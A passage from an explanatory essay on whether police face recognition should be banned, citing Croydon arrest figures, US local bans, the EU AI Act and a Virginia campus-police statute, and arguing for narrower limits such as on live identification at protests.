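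A complete ban would also let some dangerous people go free. The Home Office credits fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also reports that crime there fell 10.5 per cent from the previous year, but that comparison alone can't show that the cameras caused the fall.

More than twenty American jurisdictions have banned police face recognition, according to the ACLU of Maryland, but a ban can be narrower. Maryland's model policy forbids live use but allows searches of stored photographs. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned live identification by police in public places, with exceptions. The strongest candidates for a ban are live identification at protests, where the harm to innocent people is greatest and wanted people may be few, and drawing weapons because of an unchecked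 alert. Searches of stored photographs for serious crimes are easier to defend if police must have independent evidence before an arrest.

Since 1 July 2026, *§ 23.1-815.1* of the Code of Virginia has forbidden campus police to buy or use face recognition unless a statute expressly allows it. To lift such a ban, a legislature would have to debate face recognition specifically, and it could write the permitted actions and minimum probabilities into the same law.
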